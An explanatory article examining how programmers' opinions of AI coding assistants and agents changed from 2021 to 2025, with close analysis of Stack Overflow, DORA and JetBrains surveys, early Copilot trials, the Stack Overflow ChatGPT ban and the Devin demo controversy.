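# How software engineers' beliefs about AI capabilities formed and shifted

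## What programmers' beliefs about AI are and how they are measured

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code that produces text, including code, in response to a request. Professional programmers have had tools built on these models since 2021, and their opinions of the tools have shifted more than once. These opinions also matter outside the profession, because engineers bring them to the companies that build the models and open-source maintainers base project rules on them. Most of what is known about programmers' opinions comes from a few imperfect sources, and headlines based on those sources often treat several different opinions as one.

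### Assistants and agents

The first of these tools worked much like the autocomplete on a phone. A programmer types the start of a line, the tool proposes the rest, and the programmer accepts it, changes it or keeps typing. GitHub, the code-hosting company that sells the assistant Copilot, still offers this feature, which *Agent mode 101* calls code completion. Chat tools came next. With these, the programmer describes a problem, gets back a block of code and decides where it goes. Both are coding assistants, tools that suggest or write code while a person directs each step.

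A coding agent works on a whole task. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of fixing a project's failing tests (small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should). The agent runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error messages, finds, reads and edits the relevant files, then runs the tests again. A person can interrupt at any point but need not be involved until there is a finished change to review. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which a language model uses outside tools in a loop and the result of each action goes back into the model until the task counts as complete.

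The line between AI coding assistants and agents is fading. *Agentic Education* (2026) places the tools on a spectrum of autonomy and notes that Copilot has gained an agent mode, while the code editor Cursor has grown from a chat assistant into a full agent. This makes survey answers harder to interpret. The 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, separated the two when it asked about use. It found that 31% of respondents used agents at work at least occasionally, and another 14% used AI only in "copilot/autocomplete mode". But its question about trust covered "AI tools" in general, so the resulting percentage combines opinions of autocomplete with opinions of agents.

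### Five beliefs

A programmer can believe that AI tools are useful, produce correct output, speed up the programmer's own work, will reach a certain ability by a certain date, or threaten the programmer's job. None of these beliefs implies any of the others.

The usual measure of perceived usefulness is favorability, the share of respondents who call their view of using AI tools very or somewhat favorable. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) it was 60%. Trust, meaning how far a programmer relies on the output being correct, was much lower in the same survey, where 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. Favorability and trust are different beliefs, since at least 27% of respondents (60% minus 33%) favored tools whose accuracy they did not say they trusted. By the same subtraction, at least 14% worked with AI every day without saying they trusted it.

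Beliefs about speed are people's estimates of their own work, usually made from memory, and they depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Stack Overflow reported in 2025 that 52% of developers felt a positive effect on their productivity, but it had asked whether AI tools or agents had changed how they complete development work in the past year, which could include changes that didn't make them more productive. It asked agent users more directly whether they agreed that agents had increased their productivity, and 69% did.

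Unlike the other beliefs, a forecast has a date, so it can be checked later. Large surveys have been less useful for measuring forecasts. In its 2025 survey, Stack Overflow asked respondents to imagine a future in which AI can do most coding tasks, and then asked in what situations they would still turn to a person for help. The answers show something about what programmers value in colleagues, but not when they expect such a future to arrive.

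The news outlet Tech Brew (2025) reported from the same survey that 64% of developers did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, down from 68% the year before. This belief depends on employers as much as on software, since a programmer who thinks the tools are poor can still fear losing work if a manager disagrees.

An invented respondent, Petra, shows how the five can coexist. She maintains claims software at an insurance company. Every morning she gives an agent a chore she dislikes, such as writing tests for old code, and she would be annoyed to lose it. She reads every line it produces, because last month it referred to a database column that did not exist. She thinks it saves her half an hour a day but has never timed herself. She has watched it go from useless to decent in eighteen months and expects it to handle a week-long database migration unaided by the end of next year. She isn't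 worried about her job, because most of it is finding out what the claims department wants. A survey would record Petra as a daily user, favorable, and distrustful. Articles could accurately cite her answers as evidence either that programmers have embraced AI or that they have become disillusioned with it.

Many people share her view on trust. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller Stack Overflow survey in which 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI.

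### Surveys of volunteers

The best-known numbers come from large online surveys that anyone may fill in. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) charts the Stack Overflow survey results and notes that they may not represent developers worldwide. Respondents choose to take part, Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and frequent users of the site are more likely to see it.

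In the notes to its 2025 survey, *How do you feel about the length of the survey this year?* (2025), Stack Overflow acknowledged that highly engaged users were more likely to notice the prompts to take it, and that a Reddit advertising campaign supplied under 2% of responses. In *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), it asked people who had finished the questionnaire to share it widely, which adds respondents' friends to the sample.

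A large sample does not correct this distortion. The 2025 results rest on 49,009 responses, but more volunteers of the same kind only give a more precise picture of that kind of volunteer. The direction of the distortion is uncertain, though the survey may make programmers look less favorable toward AI than they are. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% reported visiting the site less for simple questions, and programmers who now take every question to an AI model may be the least likely to see the invitation. People with a grievance about AI also have a reason to complete a long questionnaire. The total number of responses can also overstate how many people answered a particular question. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, of which 14,428 answered the question on favorability.

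Some surveyors try to correct for who responds. JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, recruited respondents for its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) through advertisements on many platforms and its own channels. According to the survey's notes, it then weighted the 24,534 responses to match estimates of how many developers each country has, how many are employed, which languages they use and whether they use JetBrains products. One French developer might stand for 180. The company cut the share of its own users by a further 10% and still warned that some bias was likely. Surveyors can weight only for traits they can estimate from other sources. They can't weight for what programmers think of AI, because nobody has an independent count of it.

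*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a 2025 study of how professionals use agents, deliberately sought likely enthusiasts by inviting GitHub users from projects connected with AI, including Cursor and Claude Code. This is a sensible way to learn how such people work, but it can't show how common they are.

Changes in question wording make years even harder to compare. Until 2025 Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their development process. In 2026, according to Our World in Data, it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and had respondents tick the kinds they used. It also stopped asking whether they were developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to define professional developers differently. Stack Overflow reworded its trust question that year too.

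### Forum posts

Researchers also collect programmers' posts on forums such as Reddit and Hacker News, often tens of thousands at a time, and score them with software. The main advantage of these posts is that they are dated. A post from March 2023 shows what a programmer was willing to write at the time, whereas a survey respondent asked later about that month has to rely on memory.

Forum posts are a skewed sample of programmers' beliefs about AI, because most programmers never post and a small number of members write a large share of the text on most forums. People also tend to write when something has delighted or infuriated them, so ordinary experiences get left out. The posts are also hard to score, because software that measures sentiment, the emotional tone of a text, doesn't necessarily measure stance, whether the author is for or against a particular thing. For example, a programmer's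 bitter complaint that Copilot has been down all afternoon is negative in tone but shows a strong attachment to Copilot.

AI tools can also change who posts on a forum. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that new posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 a month within six months of ChatGPT's release. If the people who found ChatGPT most helpful left, the remaining posts would sound more skeptical even though no individual had become more skeptical.

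### Records of use

Logs and public code show what programmers do, which can differ from what they report. Sergeyuk and colleagues analyzed two years of logs, from October 2022 to October 2024, from 800 users of JetBrains programming software, half of whom had adopted the company's AI assistant. They also surveyed 62 other professionals who used AI. In the logs, the number of characters that AI users typed each month grew by 587 a month, against 75 for the comparison group, and deletions grew by 102 a month, against about 8. In the survey, 82% reported higher productivity, but half saw no change in how often they edited their own code. This gap suggests that programmers may misjudge their own habits, but the logs and the survey covered different people, so it cannot show that any one programmer did.

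The logs may also miss AI use in the comparison group. Its 400 members had never used JetBrains' own assistant, but they could have used ChatGPT in a browser all day.

Counts of agent use in public code also miss some cases. Milanese and colleagues identified agents' work by the traces it leaves, such as the names of bot accounts or a line crediting the agent as co-author. Anthropic's guide explains how to remove that line. Code without traces is therefore, in the words of Milanese and colleagues, "primarily rather than exclusively human-authored", and counts of this type are best read as minimums. One such count, which they cite, found traces of agents in between 22% and 29% of 128,018 active GitHub projects as of February 2026.

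Records say little about belief in any case. A programmer whose employer requires an agent leaves the same traces as one who loves it.

### Experiments

A randomized controlled trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, such as working with or without AI, so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to the condition. Such trials are the best way to check whether programmers' beliefs about speed are true, and there is little else to compare their estimates with. In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, developers took 19% longer with AI but estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

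The weakness of controlled studies is that their results may not generalize. In a review of this literature, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) point out that many of these studies cover a single session and use tasks set by the researchers. They also find the METR result hard to generalize because the sample was small and the tasks varied. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, since programmers unwilling to give up AI for half of the tasks have good reason not to sign up. And the models change so fast that participants may have stopped using the tools a trial tested by the time anyone reads the results.

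Most trials measure developers' performance but not their opinions. Vella and Blincoe discuss an exception, a trial that compared developers' beliefs before and after they gained access to an AI assistant. It lasted three weeks, and the researchers who conducted it recommended that later studies run for six months to a year.

### Following the same people

Suppose that 1,000 programmers answer a survey and 700 are favorable toward AI. Over the next year, 250 of those 700 stop visiting the website that hosts the survey, so they miss the new questionnaire. Everyone else answers as before. Favorability falls from 70% to 60% (450 out of 750), and journalists could report that programmers are becoming less favorable toward AI even though nobody has changed their mind.

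Stack Overflow's favorability figure fell from over 70% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. The published percentages alone cannot show whether departures caused the fall because, as Vella and Blincoe note, each year's survey samples a different population. Comparisons within one year have the same difficulty. In 2026, 71% of Stack Overflow's daily AI users had a positive view of AI, against 62% of all respondents. Daily use may have improved people's opinion of AI, or people who already liked the tools may use them more.

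To tell these apart, a researcher has to put the same questions to the same people again. Vella and Blincoe did so with professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Of 158 eligible participants at the start, 95 also completed the second questionnaire. One item asked whether AI had them spending more or less time reviewing code, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average among the 88 people they could compare barely moved, from 2.93 to 3.16, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Underneath it, 40% had raised their rating, 23% had lowered it and 38% had given the same one. A pair of separate surveys would have shown a flat line. (Some of that movement is probably noise, since people do not always give the same answer twice even when nothing has happened.)

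Studies that survey the same developers more than once are rare and usually small. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) surveyed 27 developers at an Italian software company and 17 of them again six months later, but the answers were anonymous, so it could not match each person's two replies. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) matched replies using coded identifiers and found only small to modest shifts over a year among the 11 of its 29 participants who remained. Dropout can create a selection effect, in which the people measured differ from those left out. The study found no significant difference in experience, role or country between those who stayed and those who left, which is reassuring. However, it admitted only current users of AI assistants, so it could not record the opinions of people who had tried the tools and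 given up.

Even a perfect record of a person's answers may not show why those answers changed, because the tools they are judging also change. Over those six months, 82% of Vella and Blincoe's matched participants changed the combination of tools they used, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. An engineer who distrusted AI in October and trusted it in April may have changed their mind about the same tool or formed a first opinion of a different one.

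## From the first assistants to general use, 2021 to 2024

### Copilot, 2021 and 2022

Programmers began arguing about AI coding tools in the summer of 2021, when very few had used one. On June 29, GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot with limited places. The assistant ran on Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on a large body of public source code. Editors could already complete variable names or list available functions, but Copilot proposed whole lines and functions, and programmers could get one by describing it in a comment.

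Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote on Hacker News that hundreds of the company's own developers used Copilot every day and that their most common reaction was the exploding-head emoji (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). The Hacker News thread passed 1,200 comments within a day or two. Outsiders were less sure about the tool, and Visual Studio Magazine described one Reddit reader's question, "can this replace our jobs?", as the latest round of a years-old argument.

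Some early commenters distinguished easy programming from hard programming. On the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2021), in *GitHub is my copilot*, expected Copilot to take over drudgery and some low-end work, but thought it was "a very, very long way" from doing the harder work safely. Another reader, Hattifnattar (2021), predicted that it would mainly help people who write junk code to write more of it. The site's editor, corbet (2021), had heard throughout his career that programmers would soon say what they wanted and let the computer figure it out. He also raised copyright questions that later went to court.

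Companies often have their own function for downloading something from the web, one that applies their security settings. The writer of the newsletter *Musings on computer systems* expected Copilot to miss that function and suggest the standard one that any search would turn up, so he called it "Stack Overflow, but in your editor", though he suspected it was a bigger deal than his gut told him. The concern about context was still common three years later, when 63% of the people who answered Stack Overflow's question about AI at work said that the tools lacked context about their team's code.

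GitHub put Copilot on general sale on June 21, 2022, for $10 a month. GitHub (2022) said in its announcement that 1.2 million developers had joined the preview and that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in files where they had turned it on, in popular languages such as Python. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* led with the finding that developers accepted only 26% of the suggestions. ITPro also reported that Copilot wrote an average of about 27% of the code across all languages. GitHub warned that Copilot did not test the code it suggested and could take in only a small part of a project.

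The low acceptance rate is weaker evidence against Copilot than ITPro's headline implied. Programmers can ignore a bad suggestion in a moment, so the tool can be useful even if it is wrong three times in four. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study that observed programmers using the tool, found two patterns. Sometimes they knew what the code should look like and used Copilot to save typing and avoid having to recall function names. At other times they did not know how to proceed and looked through suggestions for an approach. A wrong suggestion can do more harm in the second case, because a programmer who doesn't know the right answer may build on it.

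### The first experiments

Researchers ran the first experiments on this early Copilot, and their figures are now out of date. *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) reports that Codex solved 29% of unseen programming problems with one attempt at each, and 72% with a hundred. Nobody in these studies used an agent or a chat window. The results are still useful because they show how people judge a tool.

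Vaithilingam and colleagues had 24 people write two short Python programs each, one with Copilot and one with IntelliSense, the ordinary completion feature of the editor Visual Studio Code. The three possible tasks were deleting columns from a data file, collecting the links on a web page, and plotting a graph. Participants had 20 minutes for each program. The researchers varied the order of tasks and tools so that practice would not favor either tool.

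Afterwards, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, and 23 said it was more helpful than IntelliSense. They took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five attempts with Copilot failed, compared with two with IntelliSense, which could also be due to chance. The averages exclude unfinished attempts, so they probably make Copilot look slightly faster than it was.

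Participants said they preferred Copilot because it gave them something to start from instead of an empty file, even when the code was wrong, and saved them from searching online. But half of them found its code hard to understand or change, and only ten felt more confident in it than in IntelliSense's suggestions. Three of the five failures began with incorrect code from Copilot, and participants spent a long time debugging code they had not written.

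Each participant tried both tools, which made the study good for comparing preferences. But with only 24 participants, 23 of them students, it could have missed a moderate gain in speed. It still shows that people can strongly prefer a tool that doesn't visibly save them time.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, studied how productive developers felt when using GitHub Copilot. The researchers, all at GitHub, emailed 17,420 people in the Copilot preview and matched 2,047 replies to logs of their use of the tool over four weeks. The questionnaire had 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged the answers into one score, then looked for the logged behavior that best predicted that score.

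The best predictor of the productivity score was the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that the programmer accepted. Its correlation with the score was 0.24, compared with 0.17 for suggestions still in the file, unedited, ten minutes later. Ziegler and colleagues took this to mean that a rough suggestion worth editing can help as much as a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes.

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's scores, so other factors explained most of the differences in how productive programmers felt. The study could not show that accepting suggestions caused the feeling, or that the feeling was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues made this point themselves with the example of a developer whose faulty tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, which does not make the developer more productive. Their respondents were preview users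 who had agreed to receive email from GitHub, so the survey probably missed many people who had tried Copilot and lost interest.

The best-known number from this period came from a randomized controlled trial. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022 and assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. All of them had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed 12 automated tests. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

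Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, although that pattern could be due to chance.

Unlike the other two studies, this trial supports a causal claim, but only about one small program that people new to the project wrote from scratch, with bonuses for speed. Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they said their result might not carry over to large projects where developers work together. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

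Later trials found smaller gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that every study extending the work to a broader population found a smaller gain than GitHub's, and that the largest peer-reviewed field experiment, at three organizations, found a gain about half as large. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial inside a large company, developers with AI were about 21% faster.

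Peng and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the gain from Copilot. Those who had used it estimated 35% on average, well below the measured 55.8%, whereas METR's developers in 2025 overestimated. Those who had worked without it watched a one-minute demonstration video and also estimated 35% on average. Because the two averages matched, the estimates probably reflect general expectations more than participants' sense of their own time.

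### ChatGPT and the ban on its answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Programmers could now paste an error message into a web page and get back an explanation and a block of code for free. Many posted the results directly to Stack Overflow, where volunteers filter out bad answers. Within days, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers generated by ChatGPT.

Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because checking them took too much work. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators thought that too few of the answers were correct and that accepting them would harm both the site and the people who came to it for help. Before ChatGPT, wrong answers to programming questions had usually looked wrong or taken some effort to write. ChatGPT's mistakes looked plausible, and people without the knowledge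 to check them could produce them in seconds. Someone who knew the subject then had to read each answer closely. The Decoder reported that thousands of these answers swamped the volunteers.

The moderators could no longer keep up with judging each post on its merits, so they based the ban on where the text came from. Vice reported that they threatened sanctions against anyone they believed had posted ChatGPT's text, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

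The Python language's discussion forum faced the same problem, and its members debated whether to copy the ban or treat AI answers case by case, like any other unhelpful reply. One participant in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* argued for a ban, saying ChatGPT "has no concept of correctness". Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* was less absolute, describing ChatGPT as a tool that could be shockingly accurate but also "loudly and confidently wrong".

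Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers was weak evidence about whether ChatGPT was useful to the person asking the question. A programmer who gets a wrong answer in private can run the code and find out, and no volunteer has to read it. In the site's survey the following spring, 83% of respondents who used AI tools used ChatGPT and 56% used Copilot.

### GPT-4 and the first large survey

GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023. OpenAI reported that it solved 67% of 164 short Python problems. Two years earlier, Codex had solved 29% of the same problems with one attempt at each. Horace He, an engineer who worked on machine-learning software, tried GPT-4 that day on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. He suspected that the old problems had been in the training data. If so, the model might do well on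 familiar exercises but fail on the private code that programmers worked on at their companies.

Other engineers were shaken. In April Kent Beck, who created the influential method extreme programming, overcame his reluctance to try ChatGPT. He wrote on Twitter that 90% of his skills had just lost their value, while the other 10% had become far more powerful. His reaction is an early public example of AI skill threat, the worry that AI will make present skills obsolete, mixed with excitement about the skills that remained valuable.

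Stack Overflow's surveys suggest that most programmers were favorable toward AI tools but did not fully trust them, rather than being shocked like Beck or exasperated like the moderators. In a small survey in March 2023, Stack Overflow (2023) found developers "equal parts curious and skeptical". In its main survey, published in June, 44% said they used AI tools in their development work and another 26% planned to. *Hype or not?* (Stack Overflow, 2023) reported that 77% were favorable toward using the tools, but only 3% highly trusted their accuracy and 39% somewhat trusted it. (The press release's headline gives total trust as 48%, but its text gives 42%, which matches the detailed answers.) *Developers* (Wright, 2023) reported that 27% distrusted the output and 31% were undecided.

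Developers liked AI tools more than they trusted them from the first year of measurement. Stack Overflow's analysts described a "complexity cliff", a point past which AI could no longer handle the nuances of a problem and a person had to take over. Still, 77% of respondents expected writing code with AI to look somewhat or very different within a year.

Vendors reported much higher use. A survey GitHub published that same month found that 92% of 500 developers at large American companies had used an AI coding tool at work or in their own time. The difference from Stack Overflow's 44% comes partly from the question, which counted anyone who had tried a tool once, and partly from the sample, since Stack Overflow's respondents came from 185 countries and companies of every size. According to Shani, in *Survey reveals AI's impact on the developer experience*, GitHub's respondents expected AI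 to make their existing process more efficient but did not think it would change how people make software. In GitHub's *2024 Developer Survey United States* (2024), 99% of respondents reported using AI coding tools at work.

### Devin

On March 12, 2024, the startup Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent it called the first AI software engineer. It cited as evidence Devin's result on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Devin fixed about 14% of the reported problems without help, while the best earlier system had fixed about 2%.

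Cognition also released videos, and in one it claimed that Devin had completed a paid job on Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through that video step by step in April. The client had asked for instructions on running an image-recognition model on a cloud server. Brown showed that Devin had not delivered them, and that some of the bugs it fixed in the video were in files it had created. He did the work himself in about half an hour, while the timestamps in the video spanned several hours.

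Most programmers could not test Devin themselves until December 2024, when Cognition, which had given few people access, began selling it for $500 a month. Three researchers at the AI company Answer.AI then gave it 20 tasks and published the results in January 2025. Devin succeeded at three and failed at fourteen, and the results of the other three were unclear. The researchers were most bothered that they could not predict which tasks would work, which made Devin much harder to use.

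Brown's criticism of the Devin video and Cognition's benchmark score were both sound. Devin did not do what the video claimed, and a programmer who had paid for it in 2024 because of the video would have been disappointed. But the jump from 2% to 14% on real bug reports was large, and the debunked video gave people who looked no further a reason to ignore that improvement.

### What programmers expected at the end of 2024

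Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), run two months after Devin's announcement, has the first figures that can be compared with an earlier year's.

| Share of respondents | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools in their development process | 44% | 62% |
| Plan to use them soon | 26% | 14% |
| Favorable toward using them | 77% | 72% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 42% | 43% |
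| Distrust it | 27% | 30% |

Stack Overflow suggested that disappointing results might explain the fall in favorability, but the tools may simply have reached people who were less keen to begin with, without anyone's opinion of them worsening. About 46,000 people answered the favorability question in 2024, almost exactly the number who used AI tools or planned to, so the question seems to have excluded the 24% with no such plans. Favorable users and planners therefore made up about 54% of everyone who answered the AI questions. If Stack Overflow limited the question in the same way in 2023, the figure for that year is also about 54% (77% of 70%).

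The near-identical trust figures may not be directly comparable either. In 2023 Stack Overflow reported trust among people who used AI tools or planned to, while the number of answers in 2024 suggests that only current users saw the question. These users had at least tried the tools, and they were fairly critical of the tools' limits. Among professionals, 45% rated the tools bad or very bad at complex tasks, and about 3% rated them very good.

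That judgment helps explain why so few felt threatened. Asked whether AI was a threat to their current job, 68% said no, 12% said yes and 20% were not sure. Among those still learning to code, only 58% said no. VentureBeat reported the professionals' confidence as a surprise. But the question covered only the job a person held at the time, and again it seems to have gone only to people who used AI, so the result would leave out programmers who had refused the tools out of fear for the profession.

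*Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025), a report from Google's DORA research program on software delivery, draws on the program's 2024 survey, in which 76% of respondents relied on AI for some part of their daily work. DORA estimated that when a person's use of AI rose by 25%, self-rated productivity rose by about 2%, while the stability of the team's software releases fell by about 7%. DORA attributed the drop in stability to AI making it easy to produce larger changes, which are more likely to break something. These are associations in survey answers, so they don't establish that AI was the cause, but they suggest how a programmer could sincerely report a gain that the team as a whole never saw.

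By the end of 2024, software engineers generally expected AI to help more with the same kinds of work. About three quarters of Stack Overflow's survey respondents thought AI would be more integrated into how they wrote code a year later. About 80% said the same of testing and documentation, though only 27% used it for testing at the time. They were much less keen to hand over decisions, and 42% had no interest in using AI for project planning and 41% had none in using it to deploy and monitor software.

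Few people in these surveys had a chance to say what they expected of agents. Stack Overflow did not ask about agents until the following year, according to *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and its questions about the future covered only the next twelve months.

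## More use and less trust: opinion in 2025

In June 2025 Stack Overflow and Google's DORA program were both surveying programmers about AI. Both found more people using it than a year earlier. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who trusted AI output fell by ten percentage points, but the share of DORA's who trusted it at least somewhat rose by nine. Stack Overflow titled its press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), though it had asked the trust question for only three years.

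### The Stack Overflow survey

Stack Overflow collected its 49,009 responses between May 29 and June 23, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). About 33,700 respondents answered the questions on AI.

| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools in their development process | 62% | 79% |
| Plan to use them soon | 14% | 5% |
| Don't use them and don't plan to | 24% | 16% |
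| Favorable toward using them | 72% | 60% |
| Unfavorable | 6% | 20% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 30% | 46% |

In 2025, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% in 2024. Some of the growth in use may come from the wording of the question. In 2024 respondents could only report using AI by answering yes, but in 2025, as Our World in Data notes, Stack Overflow asked how often they used it. Occasional users might have answered no in 2024 but chosen "monthly or infrequently" in 2025, an option 14% of respondents picked. Without that group, the share using AI is 65%, barely above the year before. Still, 47% of respondents and 51% of professionals used AI tools every day.

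The most common complaint, from 66%, was about "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". Such errors are harder to notice than crashes. Code that mishandles the last day of February, for example, can pass review and fail months later. In addition, 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time, and 20% said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. Only 4% reported no problems. Nearly a quarter said they did not use AI tools regularly. If those people selected no other answer, about 86% of regular users had run into almost-right answers.

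Stack Overflow's own commentary muddled some of these results. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust at 29%, down from 40%. Those numbers match the shares who "somewhat" trusted AI in each year and leave out the 3% who trusted it highly. The results page also reported that the share of professionals who thought AI struggled with complex tasks had fallen from 35% to 29%. In the charts, those are roughly the shares who rated the tools *well* on complex tasks, so their ratings had worsened.

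Even that drop may not be real, because in 2025 Stack Overflow added an answer option for people who did not use AI for complex tasks or did not know, and 15% of professionals chose it. Among the rest, 34% rated the tools well, the same as in 2024, and 49% rated them badly, up from 45%.

Only 31% of respondents used agents at work, including 14% who used them daily, and 38% had no plans to. Of the roughly 29,000 people who answered a question about the accuracy of agents' information, 87% said they were concerned, but fewer than 10,000 respondents had said they used agents. Most of the concern therefore came from people judging agents by reputation or by their experience of chatbots. Among people who rated the effects of agents on their own work, 38% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code and 30% disagreed.

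### Who answered the questions

The falls in favorability and trust may partly reflect a change in who Stack Overflow asked. In 2024, the favorability question apparently went only to people who used AI tools or planned to. In 2025, it drew 33,412 answers, from nearly everyone who had answered the question on use. These now included people who did not use AI and had no plans to, who made up 16% of the total.

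These non-users were presumably less favorable than users, so including them would lower the percentage. The size of the drop depends on how many of them were favorable, which is unknown because the 2025 charts split favorability by experience but not by use. The table shows the result under three assumptions.

| Assumed favorability of non-users with no plans | Users and planners in 2025 (72% in 2024) | All respondents in 2024 (60% in 2025) |
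|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 54% |
| 10% | 69% | 57% |
| 20% | 67% | 59% |

The middle column compares the same kind of people in both years. The change of base explains almost all of the 12-point fall if none of the non-users were favorable, and about eight points if a fifth of them were. The last column instead adds the missing non-users to the 2024 result, and in all three cases favorability among all respondents *rose* in 2025. It would have stayed level only if about 22% of the people who had ruled out AI tools in 2024 had approved of using them.

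Some users probably did become unfavorable toward the tools. If people who used AI or planned to use it had been no more unfavorable than in 2024, more than nine in ten non-users would need to have been unfavorable to produce the 20% in the 2025 results. That seems too many, since some people don't use AI because their work or their employer rules it out. But the share who were *very* favorable hardly moved, from 24% to 23%, even though the 2025 results included non-users. If almost none of the non-users were very favorable, the share among people who used AI or planned to rose to about 27%. Both very favorable and unfavorable opinions may have become more common among people who used AI.

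The trust question had a similar problem, because only current users seem to have answered it in 2024, while everyone did in 2025. If no non-users trusted AI, about 42% of users trusted it in 2025, almost the same as the 43% in 2024. The change in respondents is less likely to explain the rise in distrust. Distrust among users would have stayed near its 2024 level only if every non-user distrusted AI, including the 5% who were about to start using it. If three quarters of non-users distrusted it, distrust among users rose from 30% to about 38%.

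The mix of countries could also have moved these averages. Among the ten countries with the most respondents, trust in AI tools was 56% in India, 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. A smaller share of Indian respondents would lower the average even if trust within each country stayed the same.

### DORA's opposite result

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals conducted from June 13 to July 21. Ninety percent used AI at work, and the median user had spent two hours with it on their most recent workday. More than 80% thought it had raised their productivity, and 59% thought it had improved their code. Most still used chat or autocomplete, and 61% had never used AI in an agent mode.

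DORA asked how much people trusted the quality of AI output, on a scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". In DORA (2024), 12% answered "not at all" and 27% "a little", a total of 39%. A year later the figures were 7% and 23%, a total of 30%.

Press coverage obscured the improvement. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reported under the heading "AI trust issues rise" that 70% of respondents trusted AI output in 2025, compared with 87.9% in 2024. Only the 2024 figure includes people who trusted AI "a little". (TechTarget also reported that 39.2% had little or no trust in 2024. The two 2024 figures add up to 127% because both include the "a little" group.) When the same answers are counted in both years, the share with at least a little trust rose from 88% to 93%, and the share with at least some trust rose from 61% to 70%.

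The rise in trust that DORA reported may partly reflect a change in its question. An earlier version of DORA's *Survey Questions* asked about trust in "AI-generated code", but *Survey Questions* (2025) asked about "AI-generated output at work", which also covers meeting notes, proofreading and summaries. A programmer could easily trust a summary more than a function. Google Cloud (2025) and DORA's own summary nevertheless described the result as a measure of trust in code. DORA also surveyed people in jobs other than programming, including product managers.

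Stack Overflow put its question to a wider group of people, which would tend to lower reported trust, and DORA broadened what people were judging, which would tend to raise it. Trust among people who already used AI to program probably changed less than either organization's figures suggest, and the direction is uncertain. A smaller survey by the team behind Solidity, a language for writing programs that run on blockchains, gives some support to Stack Overflow's level of distrust, if not to the trend. It found that 88% of 1,095 developers used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output.

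The same attitude can also produce different answers on the two surveys, because Stack Overflow offered "somewhat distrust" as an answer, while DORA's lowest option was no trust at all. A programmer who uses AI code every day and checks all of it might tick "somewhat distrust" on Stack Overflow's survey and "somewhat" trust on DORA's.

### Why use could rise without trust

Google's summary of the DORA report called the combination of wide use and limited trust a "trust paradox" (Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, was less puzzled and told TechTarget that 100% trust in AI "would be wrong". Programmers routinely use material they don't trust. DORA's interviewees compared AI output to answers on Stack Overflow, which they had always read with caution. Answers that are quick to check can be useful even if they are often wrong, as with Copilot's early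 suggestions.

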